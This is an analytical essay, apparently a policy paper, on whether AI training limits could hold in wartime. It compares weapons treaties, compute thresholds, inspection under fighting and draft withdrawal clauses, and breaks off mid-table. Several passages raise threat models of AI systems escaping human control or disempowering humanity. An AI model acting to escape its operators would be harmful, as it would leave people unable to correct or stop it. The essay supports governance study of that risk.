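The ban on possession seems to have had some effect even in Syria. Four of the six attacks in the table involved chlorine, which any water treatment plant may stock, and only two involved sarin. Syria had given up its declared arsenal by then, and replacing a large stock of nerve agent is much harder than filling a cylinder with chlorine. The hidden weapons weaken this argument, since Syria evidently could have used more than it did.

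Members and non-members can be compared for landmines, but this is nearly impossible for chemical weapons because almost every state has joined that treaty. Non-members have laid far more mines, but states that expected to need mines were less likely to join, so the comparison exaggerates the mine ban treaty's effect. Another suggestive case is Thailand, which has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its use of those weapons in 2025 contaminated six Cambodian provinces, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026).

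The five European states that left the Ottawa Convention offer better evidence that a ban can restrain governments. Several of them said they wanted mines, yet they gave notice and waited six months before leaving. This evidence is limited, however, because they were at peace, and Ukraine, which was at war, did not wait.

### Denials and the absolute wording

Syria under Assad, Russia, Sudan and Cambodia all denied the accusations against them, and none claimed that war gave it a right to use a banned weapon. Yemen admitted using mines and called this a violation.

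The war in Ukraine is some evidence that the absolute wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention has worked. Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using toxic chemicals. Under the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol, either could have defended its own use of gas as lawful retaliation, but neither makes that argument now. Arguments about tear gas have also changed. During the Vietnam War, the United States used it openly and argued that the Protocol did not cover it. The Convention expressly bans tear gas as a method of warfare, and Russia disputes the facts rather than arguing that tear gas is exempt.

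But governments also deny using gas when a treaty's wording is weaker, as Iraq did in 1988 under the Geneva Protocol. Denial also carries little risk when investigators can't reach the site.

Ukraine's attempt to suspend the Ottawa Convention is the clearest evidence against giving the phrase "under any circumstances" too much credit for states' compliance. Ukraine openly claimed a legal release from the convention, which bans mines in the same absolute terms that the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for gas. Mines carry less stigma than gas, and the wording did not make the claim too embarrassing to make.

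Assad's government denied violating the Chemical Weapons Convention and never claimed that the civil war had released it from the treaty, so its successor inherited an undisputed duty to declare and destroy the weapons it found.

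## Whether war-proof wording suits limits on AI development

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds armies in peace and war, but the binding AI rules governments have written so far exclude them.

### Military exclusions in AI law

The Council of Europe (2024) opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 leaves out three kinds of activity. "Matters relating to national defence" fall outside the convention altogether. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. The convention also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

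To enter into force, the convention needs ratifications from five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that only the EU had deposited one by September 2026, so the convention was not yet in force. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories, including every G7 member.

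The convention's final clauses make no provision for war. A party may leave at any time, and a withdrawal notice received on 5 March, for example, takes effect on 1 July whether or not the state is at war. The convention bars all reservations except one for federal states, but governments don't need a reservation to keep their freedom over military AI, because Article 3 already gives it to every party.

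The EU AI Act is a law rather than a treaty, but it draws a similar line. The text in *Article 2 Scope*, which includes the 2026 amendments, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts research and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A government that trained a very large model for its own army and never sold it would fall outside both the Act and the convention.

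The official reasons are partly about who has the power to regulate. According to *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that the drafters took the defence exclusion from the organisation's founding statute, which keeps defence out of all its work, and that international law still covers military AI. Both the Act and the convention therefore leave military AI to existing treaties and customary law, which contain no rule on how large a model a state may train.

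The exclusions are weak evidence that governments would refuse every limit on military AI, because the Council of Europe would have had to go beyond its own statute to write one, and the EU Act is largely a law on product safety. Still, the exclusions would be a bad model for a treaty meant to hold in war. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's security clause a "blanket exemption", and Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security under the EU Act. During an invasion, a government could plausibly describe almost any large training run as defence.

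The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a chemical when someone plans to use it as a weapon, whereas the AI rules exempt systems that have a military purpose.

### The purpose test for chemicals

Industry depends on toxic chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention could not simply ban them. Article II (in a copy from METI, Japan's industry ministry) defines all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception holds only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

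For example, suppose a town's waterworks treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds two grams of chlorine to each cubic metre. It uses 100 kilograms a day, so a stock of three tonnes lasts a month. Under the test, this stock is not a chemical weapon, because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, chlorine is a normal chemical for it, and a month's supply is a sensible quantity.

If inspectors found 300 tonnes of chlorine at the waterworks, its managers would have to explain why they had more than eight years' supply. No quantity of sarin would be acceptable, because sarin has no use in water treatment. If soldiers took a single cylinder of chlorine to drop on a rebel town, that cylinder would become a chemical weapon, even though it held little chlorine and was identical to the others.

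The Convention also has schedules, lists of chemicals that determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Chlorine is not on any of them. But WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the OPCW, explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. The chlorine attacks in Syria therefore broke the Convention's main promise. Because the test is intended use, it also covers compounds invented after negotiators finished the text.

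Without the purpose test, "never under any circumstances" would be unworkable, because a literal ban on holding toxic chemicals would stop waterworks from keeping chlorine. With the test, the same rule applies in peace and war. Even during a siege, a town may keep chlorine to treat its water, but the army may not put it in a bomb.

### A training run under the same test

A company might want to use 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a general-purpose model, a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It might say the model is for writing software, answering questions and helping with medical research. These purposes are all peaceful, and the company may be sincere.

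An inspector can compare the stated purpose of chlorine with the type and quantity of the chemical, but similar comparisons reveal little about the training run. The chips, the data and most of the methods would be the same if the customer were an army. The training run also has no equivalent of two grams per cubic metre, because the company can always use more computing to build a better medical assistant. It could justify 3 × 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, ten times as many.

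A model's purpose can also change after training. A waterworks has to move a chlorine cylinder out of its own stock to arm a bomber, but a company can copy its finished model to a defence ministry in hours and keep the original. The ministry can then adapt the copy with far less computing than the first training took.

A purpose test would work better for narrow models. If a laboratory trains a model on the genetics of dangerous viruses and rewards it for designing strains that evade vaccines, the data and the training goal are evidence of intent. Using such a model to make weapons would also break the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to "develop" them, whatever tools they use.

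Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable model could pursue goals of its own and that people would be unable to stop it. If they are right, a model's intended purpose is nearly irrelevant to this danger, because one that a charity trained to cure cancer could be as dangerous as one that an army trained to win a war. An owner's good intentions are much more reassuring for sarin, which harms nobody in a sealed bottle until someone releases it, than for a system that the owner cannot control.

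### Measuring size instead

A compute threshold avoids arguments about intent because it is based on the number of operations in a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be 30 times their upper limit.

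The same training run can pass one test and fail the other. The purpose test in this table is based on a hypothetical treaty that permits civilian training and forbids training for attack.

| Training run | Purpose test | Limit of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals train a diagnostic model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An army trains a model to break into an enemy's power grid with 5 × 10²³ | Forbidden | Within the limit, though monitors might refuse approval |
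| A company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ and later licenses it to an army | Allowed at first, disputed later | Forbidden from the start |

A limit on computing operations would prohibit the hospital's model and might still allow the army's. A purpose test would allow the hospital's model, but someone would have to prove what a government intends, which is hardest in wartime, when ministries classify their plans. Counting operations therefore has an advantage in a treaty that must work between enemies, because chips and electricity use leave physical evidence.

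A fixed limit on computation also weakens over time, a problem that chemical limits largely avoid. A lethal dose of sarin will be the same in 2040, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a lawful run of just under 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes almost 8 × 10²⁴ operations today. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the unchanged limit would by then permit a model more capable than R1, which it would rule out today. They suggest that the parties could revise the thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

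### Arguments for limits that hold in war

Supporters of absolute limits argue that AI could do harm that no peace agreement can reverse. Scher and colleagues argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could permanently disempower humanity. They acknowledge that experts disagree, but think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. If they are right, war does not justify taking the risk, because both sides would be equally exposed to it, whoever won.

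The best reply accepts the danger but doubts that the proposed limit marks where it begins. Developers have already trained models above 10²⁴ operations without humans losing control of the world. A limit at that level is therefore a safety margin, and governments find it hard to treat a margin as inviolable while enemy troops are advancing. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody knows where the danger begins, so the only safe limit is one well below it. That is a good reason to choose a cautious number, but a weaker reason to make one particular number unalterable.

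States outside the war would also have reason to object if the limit were dropped. Anti-personnel mines mostly harm people near the minefield, whereas a system that escaped its operators, or a model that helped criminals make a virus, could harm people anywhere. Brazil would have a strong objection if two countries on another continent risked its safety to gain an advantage over each other. A government facing conquest would reply that the danger to Brazil is speculative compared with the certain danger it faces itself, and that states which want it to keep the limit should help defend it. This reply has moral force, especially if the bystanders are doing nothing to help. But they would still be at risk, and the reply is an argument for pairing the limit with military or economic support.

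A government has most reason to cut corners when it is losing a war, and it will then have less patience for safety tests and fewer independent people checking the work. A limit that lapses when war begins would therefore be absent during the most dangerous training runs. Even in peacetime, each side would keep chips and data ready for the day the limit ended. Sceptics answer that desperate governments break absolute promises anyway, as Ukraine has done with landmines, and that open violations may damage the treaty more than a controlled exception would. The Ukrainian case supports the first point, but it is less clear that an exception would stay controlled if each government could decide when to invoke it.

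### Arguments against them

Military value is the most obvious difficulty. A well-equipped army can usually do without gas, but a single, more capable AI model could help it find weaknesses in enemy networks, sort intelligence, plan supplies and design equipment. There is little reason to expect governments to give up such models as readily as gas.

Supporters can reply that a training limit takes away only the next model. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications, so an army could keep using the systems it already had. If both sides obey the limit, neither gains an advantage from a larger model. This argument works reasonably well for two parties that can check on each other. It fails for a state whose enemy never joined, which would be in Ukraine's position with a technology that may matter more than mines.

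AI training also lacks the stigma of poison gas. Many people had seen what gas did to soldiers before governments banned its use in 1925, and landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs. A training run has no visible victims, and millions of voters use the resulting products, so mass protests against training above a set number of operations seem unlikely.

However, stigma can also grow after a treaty is signed. Most armies regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment a few years before the Ottawa Convention, and by 2025 even the governments that left the treaty felt obliged to explain themselves. But this example shows only that a treaty can strengthen a moral feeling that campaigners have already created. An AI disaster might create such a feeling quickly, but waiting for a disaster would be unwise if the worst fears about AI are correct.

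A more technical objection is that a limit fixed for all circumstances may be too loose within a few years, or needlessly strict if researchers learn to make large models safe. The answer is to fix the duty and let the parties revise the number. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did something similar in 2019, when they added Novichok nerve agents to its schedules without changing the main ban. But the convention's purpose test already covered Novichoks, so they were banned even before the schedules listed them. An out-of-date compute threshold would leave a gap in an AI treaty, and the parties would have to agree on new numbers while some of them were at war.

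Finally, states may refuse to join, or withdraw before a war prevents them from leaving. Robert Kolb raises the first worry in his Lieber Institute essay on landmines, and the five European withdrawals support the second. An AI treaty would need wider membership than the Ottawa Convention, which has lasted for decades without Russia, China or the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think even an American and Chinese halt would probably gain only a couple of years unless it extended to other countries.

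A government judges a limit partly by how it constrains rivals. If the United States expects China to drop the limit as soon as a crisis over Taiwan begins, it gains little from China's signature, and China can reason the same way about the United States. For those two powers, a limit that holds in war could be a reason to join. A smaller state next to a hostile country outside the treaty gains much less, and would have good reason to stay out unless stronger members promised to protect it.

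The arguments for absolute limits are strong when the danger would threaten every state no matter who won the war, but much weaker when the parties mainly want to stop their rivals from gaining a military advantage.

### What happens when inspectors cannot get in

Both sets of arguments depend on the parties being able to find out who is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has had to work during two recent wars.

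On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations on inspections. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August, and they visited undamaged sites over the following months. By November they still had not regained access to the bombed enrichment plants.

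The agency estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The inspectors could no longer say where all of it was. They had lost "continuity of knowledge," the unbroken record that lets them account for material from one visit to the next.

Iran remained a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout 2025, which kept its inspection agreement in force, so it was still legally required to admit inspectors after the bombing of its nuclear sites. But Iranian officials accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of helping to make the attack possible, and a new Iranian law made further inspections depend on the security of the sites. Whether or not the accusation is fair, any government would hesitate to show inspectors around a site that its enemy had just bombed.

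Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and the IAEA has kept a small team of inspectors there since that September, despite the fighting. The team monitors nuclear safety as well as nuclear material. Its members have had to cross the front line to reach the plant, and in December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles during a change of staff. They have sometimes waited months to see parts of the plant, such as the reactor roofs.

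The difference seems to come more from what each government wanted than from the wording of the agreements. Neither Russia nor Ukraine would benefit from a reactor accident at Zaporizhzhia, and both have tolerated the agency's presence. Iran may have wanted its enemies to remain unsure about its uranium. Zaporizhzhia is also easier to monitor, because its reactors do not move and the inspectors mostly need to confirm that nothing has changed.

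Data centres would be harder to monitor than either. At the speed assumed earlier, ten thousand chips reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and a thousand chips take 29 days. A few months without inspectors, as in Iran, would be enough for a large forbidden training run and several smaller ones. Inspectors who return can weigh the uranium they find, but a government could copy a forbidden model to a few storage drives, delete the records of the run and tell the inspectors that its chips had been answering soldiers' questions.

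Some checks would survive a war better than others. Scher and colleagues want to combine site visits with chip tracking, measurements of power use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Satellites can still detect a large data centre during a war, and other states can count the chips they sold to its owner. Such evidence can show that a site is active, but not whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information, which is much more serious in a war, when a leak could help an enemy target missiles.

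A limit that nobody can verify is still binding and has some practical value. A government that breaks it has to lie, and engineers who object have a rule to point to. If the government falls or loses the war, inspectors can return and demand an account, as they did in Syria. During the war, though, an unverified limit does little to reassure the enemy. Each side has to guess whether the other is complying, and may lose if it guesses wrong. A government that complies cannot prove it, so its enemy may start a forbidden training run out of fear.

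This weakens the case for absolute wording most where compliance depends on trust between the warring states, and less where a government would want to keep its duties whatever its enemy did.

### Three groups of obligations

| Possible obligation | Suitable wording | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons | Absolute | The harm is irreversible, and governments want to keep control of their own weapons |
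| Never train or adapt a model to help make biological or chemical weapons | Absolute | The purpose is already unlawful for parties to the existing bans |
| Never publish the parameters of models above an agreed level of danger | Absolute | Nobody can recall the copies, and secrecy usually serves an army at war |
| Keep training runs below a compute threshold | Adjustable number | The same number permits more capable models each year |
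| Seek approval for medium-sized runs | Adjustable number | The risk and the workload change with the technology |
| Keep certain models out of certain weapons | Adjustable list | Uses range from route planning to choosing targets |
| Admit inspectors to sites near the fighting | Neither | The host cannot guarantee access or safety |
| Make AI fair, transparent and well supervised | Neither | The duty is too broad for a ban and has no quantity to adjust |

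The absolute duties in the table are narrow, and a state loses little by keeping them even if its enemy does not. The American and Chinese presidents moved towards the nuclear duty in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, not a treaty, and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, but neither country gains much by handing the decision to a machine.

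Inspection needs its own wartime rules. A state could not keep a promise to admit inspectors "under any circumstances" if the access road were being shelled, and changing a numerical limit would not help. It can more honestly promise to keep its records and seals intact, accept remote checks where they still work, and let inspectors back in when the fighting moves away. The broad duties on fairness and transparency resemble duties in human rights treaties, some of which a government can openly suspend in an emergency and restore later.

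The training limit is the hardest case for war-proof wording, because the number must change even though the duty to obey it might stay fixed. If the parties believe that any model above the limit could escape human control, the duty should hold in every war, and the treaty should include a procedure for changing the number. If they mainly fear falling behind one another, a state whose enemy ignores the limit has a much stronger claim to be released from the duty, and absolute wording would probably lead that state to leave the treaty before the war began.

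## Drafting a wartime clause for a frontier AI treaty

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits the size of the AI models a state may train. The Council of Europe's convention is not in force and does not cover national defence, and talks between the United States and China have not produced a limit on training.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents would justify using it, as the Greek technology site InfoCom points out.

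The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover tests of advanced models, human control, and alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported only a general wish to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes what sounds more like a limit, but neither government's account mentions training. Interfax-Ukraine reports that Trump rejected any global regulation that could restrain AI at the Asia-Pacific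 summit in the same city.

The United Nations is no closer to a limit. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked states to agree on a framework for AI risks by 2027 (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, but talks on a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

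### Exit terms in the published drafts

Researchers have filled some of the gap with proposals. Three of these proposals set terms for withdrawal, and all three let a state leave because of "extraordinary events", as the bans on biological and chemical weapons do.

| Proposal | Duration | Notice | Provision for war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | No end date | Six months | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Unlimited | Twelve months | None in the main promise or the withdrawal article |
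| Finke, 2026 | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Four months | None recommended |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closest to addressing war. Each party would prohibit the "civilian or military" development and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. This covers national defence, which the Council of Europe left out. But it is unclear whether the prohibition would still apply during a war, because armies also develop equipment in peacetime and the draft has no provisions on armed conflict, reservations or suspension.

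Miotti's treaty would enter into force once two states had ratified it, so if they went to war with each other, there might be no other party to argue that it still applied. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so nobody would have the power to reject a state's claim that war had released it from the treaty. Miotti was still calling for a ban in September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

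The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty makes leaving much harder. The version published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids parties to develop artificial superintelligence "by any means" (If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*). It also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an army could not defend a training run above those limits by saying it only wanted help with planning supplies. But "by any means" refers to methods rather than circumstances, and a lawyer could still argue that the ban applies only in peacetime.

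Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires a state that gives notice of withdrawal to spend the next twelve months making itself unable to build dangerous AI. It has to remove its "covered chip clusters" from its territory or permanently disable them. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover practically every serious data centre. Even after leaving, the state remains subject to "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe enforcement that begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting the work.

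These terms remove most of the benefit of leaving, but they are poorly suited to war. A state that gave notice during an invasion would have to dismantle data centres that its hospitals, banks and air defences might be using, and its enemy could learn the timetable. A treaty also cannot create duties for a state that has left it. Action against a former party would need a separate basis in international law, and the UN Charter would still limit the use of force.

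Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting parties withdraw quickly, with four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once could stay ahead. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no such outsider existed.

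Finke suggests that the same event might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That seems doubtful, because parties that chose their notice period with this event in mind have foreseen it. In a survey of older treaties, Finke mentions postponed withdrawal only as a feature of the nuclear ban, and the paper's recommendations omit it. The paper's general reasoning counts against postponing withdrawal, because Finke expects states to cheat more if an agreement leaves them too little freedom.

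### Whether an AI treaty would count as humanitarian

If a treaty is drafted without a rule on breach, a party may be able to suspend it over another party's serious violation. An AI treaty might not need such a rule if the humanitarian exception in Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention covered it.

The best argument for applying Article 60(5) to such a treaty is that retaliation would mostly endanger bystanders. The institute's preamble warns of "the deaths of all people". If that danger is real, a state that answers a forbidden training run with one of its own increases the risk to people everywhere, most of whom live in countries that did not break the treaty. Article 60(5) exists to prevent the same kind of mistake, as when a state mistreats prisoners because its enemy did so first.

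However, the argument does not fit the text well. A compute threshold restricts equipment and does not mention people, let alone people in an enemy's hands. Robert Kolb regards even the landmine treaty, which bans a weapon with thousands of identifiable victims, as primarily a disarmament treaty. A preamble about saving lives would not be enough to change how a compute threshold is classified. If each party stays below the threshold mainly because the others do, their agreement is the kind that Article 60 allows parties to suspend after a radical change in everyone's position.

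A court that judged each provision of an AI treaty separately would probably protect a ban on letting AI choose which people to kill, but probably not a training limit, and almost certainly not the inspections. Even a generous reading of the exception would not block a plea of self-defence or changed circumstances. Negotiators who want the training limit to survive these arguments have to write that protection into the treaty.

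### An illustrative clause

The eight paragraphs below are an illustration, and no government has proposed them. They use two levels of training compute that Scher and colleagues propose. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations (the *Ceiling*), and a training run that uses more than 10²² (the *Monitored Threshold*) needs approval. Parties that fear one another more than they fear losing control of AI should move the Ceiling from paragraph 1 to paragraph 6.

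> Paragraph 1. Each Party undertakes never under any circumstances (a) to train an AI model above the Ceiling; (b) to run, publish or transfer a model that anyone has trained above the Ceiling since this Treaty entered into force; or (c) to give an AI system the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

This absolute core rules out an unwritten exception for retaliating in kind. Item (b) also bars a state from using a forbidden model that it stole from the enemy, or from training one during a war and keeping it afterwards. But the ban makes no exception for good uses. A hospital's model above the Ceiling is as unlawful as a targeting model, and an army that captured an enemy's model could not run it, even to learn how to defend against it, unless the drafters added an exception for supervised tests.

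The parties also need a way to adjust the Ceiling during a war. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which would be 27-fold over a three-year war. The institute's draft has a procedure that might work in wartime. The head of its agency can change a threshold at once if delay would be a security risk, and the change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

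OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may track ability better than a count of operations does, but measuring it requires access to the model, which inspectors would probably lose in a war.

> Paragraph 2. This Treaty applies in peace and in every armed conflict, including occupation and civil war, whoever started the conflict and whether or not the enemy is a Party. It applies to military, intelligence and civilian activities.

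This clause states what happens to the treaty in war, as Article 4 of the ILC articles allows, so nobody has to work that out from the nature of the treaty or the scale of the fighting. It also means that a state under attack cannot claim a right to suspend the treaty in self-defence, because provisions written for armed conflict override that right. Austria dropped a similar article from the landmine treaty in 1997 as superfluous, but now that Ukraine has suspended that treaty, a little repetition seems worthwhile.

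A wartime clause makes the treaty harder to negotiate. A defence ministry that might have tolerated an ambiguous text must explicitly accept that its country will keep to the Ceiling even while losing a war. Some governments would refuse to sign for that reason alone.

> Paragraph 3. No Party may make a reservation to this Treaty.

Without this sentence, a government could join while keeping a right to exceed the Ceiling if its enemy did, much as France and others did with gas. The ban on reservations may also keep out a state with a minor difficulty, such as a federal government with limited power over its regions. Drafters could relax the ban for technical annexes, as the chemical treaty does, as long as the Ceiling itself is not in one. They should also define "reservation", because Finke uses "reservation provisions" for any rule that lets parties modify a treaty later, and in that sense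 the paragraph would forbid them to adjust the Ceiling.

> Paragraph 4. No Party may suspend any part of this Treaty, or take countermeasures affecting duties under it, because another Party has broken it or because circumstances have changed. The Parties foresee that war may break out, that it may threaten a Party's survival, and that a state outside this Treaty may train models above the Ceiling.

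The first sentence of the clause displaces the general rules on breach and countermeasures, and the second is meant to block a plea of changed circumstances. A government that has signed a list of foreseen events can hardly claim later that it didn't foresee them. Ukraine would have found it very difficult to make that plea over landmines if the treaty had included such a list.

This paragraph would put a compliant state at a serious disadvantage if its enemy cheated, because the state would lose the right to respond in kind and get nothing in return. The treaty would need to offer it collective remedies like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and preferably aid as well.

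> Paragraph 5. A Party may withdraw by giving twelve months' notice with a full statement of its reasons. If it is at war with another state when the notice expires, it remains bound until six months after active hostilities end.

The clause prevents states from withdrawing during a war, and the extra six months make a brief ceasefire less useful for leaving the treaty. The postponement applies only to wars between states, so a long insurgency would not keep a government in the treaty the way it can under the Ottawa Convention. This narrower rule leaves a gap for civil wars in which foreign powers are heavily involved but deny it.

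The larger drawback is that states may leave early, as with the landmine treaty. A twelve-month notice period is three times what Finke recommends, so a state that expects an invasion will have to give notice sooner. Drafters could copy the institute's rule that a state gives up its chips when it leaves. States would then have little reason to leave early, but the rule would also deter many from joining.

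> Paragraph 6. While another state is attacking its territory, a Party may set aside its duties to report data centres, to seek approval for runs between the two thresholds and to admit inspectors, but only so far as the attack strictly requires. Within 72 hours, it must notify all Parties which duties it has set aside, what measures it has taken and why. The derogation lapses after 90 days unless a panel from states outside the war renews it. The Party must keep seals, power records and remote monitoring in place.

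Under the wartime clause, an invaded state can lawfully hide the location of its data centres, so it has less reason to reject the whole treaty. The tests of notice and strict necessity come from human rights law, while the expiry date and the panel are additions.

About 320 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could reach the Ceiling in 90 days. The time limit therefore cannot prevent a forbidden run, so the seals and remote monitoring must, and no party may derogate from them. If shelling destroys this equipment, the party should have to report the damage and let inspectors install replacements once they can reach the site.

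> Paragraph 7. Each Party shall make the acts in paragraph 1 crimes for everyone on its territory and for its citizens and companies abroad, and shall keep these laws in force during armed conflict.

Paragraph 7 bars a government from using a contractor to carry out a forbidden run, and it still applies to a company that moves its work to a data centre in a non-party state. Its weak point, as with the weapons bans, is enforcement during a war.

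Two ideas in Miotti's draft would help. States would regularly test whether they can halt a training run before or just after it crosses the limit, and they would protect whistleblowers. That protection matters more in wartime, when an engineer who reports a secret run could be prosecuted for betraying military secrets.

> Paragraph 8. No Party may assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what paragraph 1 forbids, including by supplying chips, computing time or model parameters.

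These words come largely from the chemical ban. Without them, a party could evade the treaty by paying a friendly state outside it to train a large model and then buying the results. They would also strain alliances, because a party would have to stop supplying chips to an ally under attack if the ally was using them to exceed the Ceiling.

The institute's draft goes further by requiring each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others to prevent dangerous AI development in states outside the treaty. A government can comply without helping, as long as it doesn't interfere. The duty could still stop a neutral party from obstructing sanctions against one of its own trading partners.

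### A party attacked by a state outside the treaty

Suppose state D, which never joined the treaty, has trained a model with 10²⁵ operations. It invades C, a party, on 1 March 2031, and active fighting ends on 1 March 2033. C wants a model of the same size. On the day of the invasion, C notifies the other parties that it is both suspending the treaty and withdrawing from it.

The table compares three texts. The silent treaty has a training limit, reporting and inspections, but no clause on war or exit. The suspension date includes the three months that the Vienna Convention usually gives the other parties to object, and assumes that none does.

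| C's duty | Silent treaty | Institute's draft | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below the training limit | Suspended from 1 June 2031 if the self-defence argument succeeds; ends 1 March 2032 if the treaty permits withdrawal | Ends 1 March 2032 | Ends 1 September 2033 |
| Report and admit inspectors | Same dates | Ends 1 March 2032, after C has given up its chip clusters under supervision | Can lapse from 1 March to 30 May 2031, renewable; ends 1 September 2033 |
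| Control private developers | No express duty | Ends 1 March 2032 | Ends 1 September 2033 |

Under the silent treaty, C cannot rely on a breach, because D has no treaty duties to break, so C's best argument is self-defence. A single objection would leave the question open, possibly until the war ended, and C would probably start training in the meantime. The notice period also makes a large difference, since C would be free of the treaty on 1 July 2031 under Finke's four-month period and on 1 September 2031 under Miotti's six-month period.

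Under the institute's draft, C is formally released after a year, but by then it has no large clusters left to train on. C might try to suspend the treaty instead of withdrawing, unless another article prevents it. The other parties could answer that a suspension that let C keep its chips would defeat the purpose of the withdrawal article. Kolb makes a similar argument that Ukraine's suspension had to meet the conditions for withdrawal.

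Under the draft, the remedy for C's problem is to stop D's training rather than let C copy it. The other parties may take Protective Actions against D, and none may impede reasonable measures to prevent D's work. Ukraine's lawyers complained that the landmine treaty's members had done nothing comparable about Russia. Governments might not act against a well-armed state in the middle of a war. If they didn't, C would face a stronger enemy and have no lawful way to catch up.

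The illustrative clause gives the clearest and harshest result. C stays bound for 30 months after the invasion, although D isn't bound at all. The only relief C gets is that it may keep inspectors away and its data centres secret. If C's government believed a larger model would save the country, it would very likely break its promise, and many other parties would hesitate to punish it.

### Two parties at war, one suspected of cheating

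Now suppose that E and F are both parties and go to war with each other on 1 March 2031. On 1 June, F sees from satellite images that a data centre in E is busy. F suspects a training run above the limit, but E insists that it is only running an existing model for its army. F gives notice of suspension and withdrawal the same day. As before, the fighting ends on 1 March 2033.

| F's duty | Silent treaty | Institute's draft | Illustrative clause |
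|---|---|---|---|
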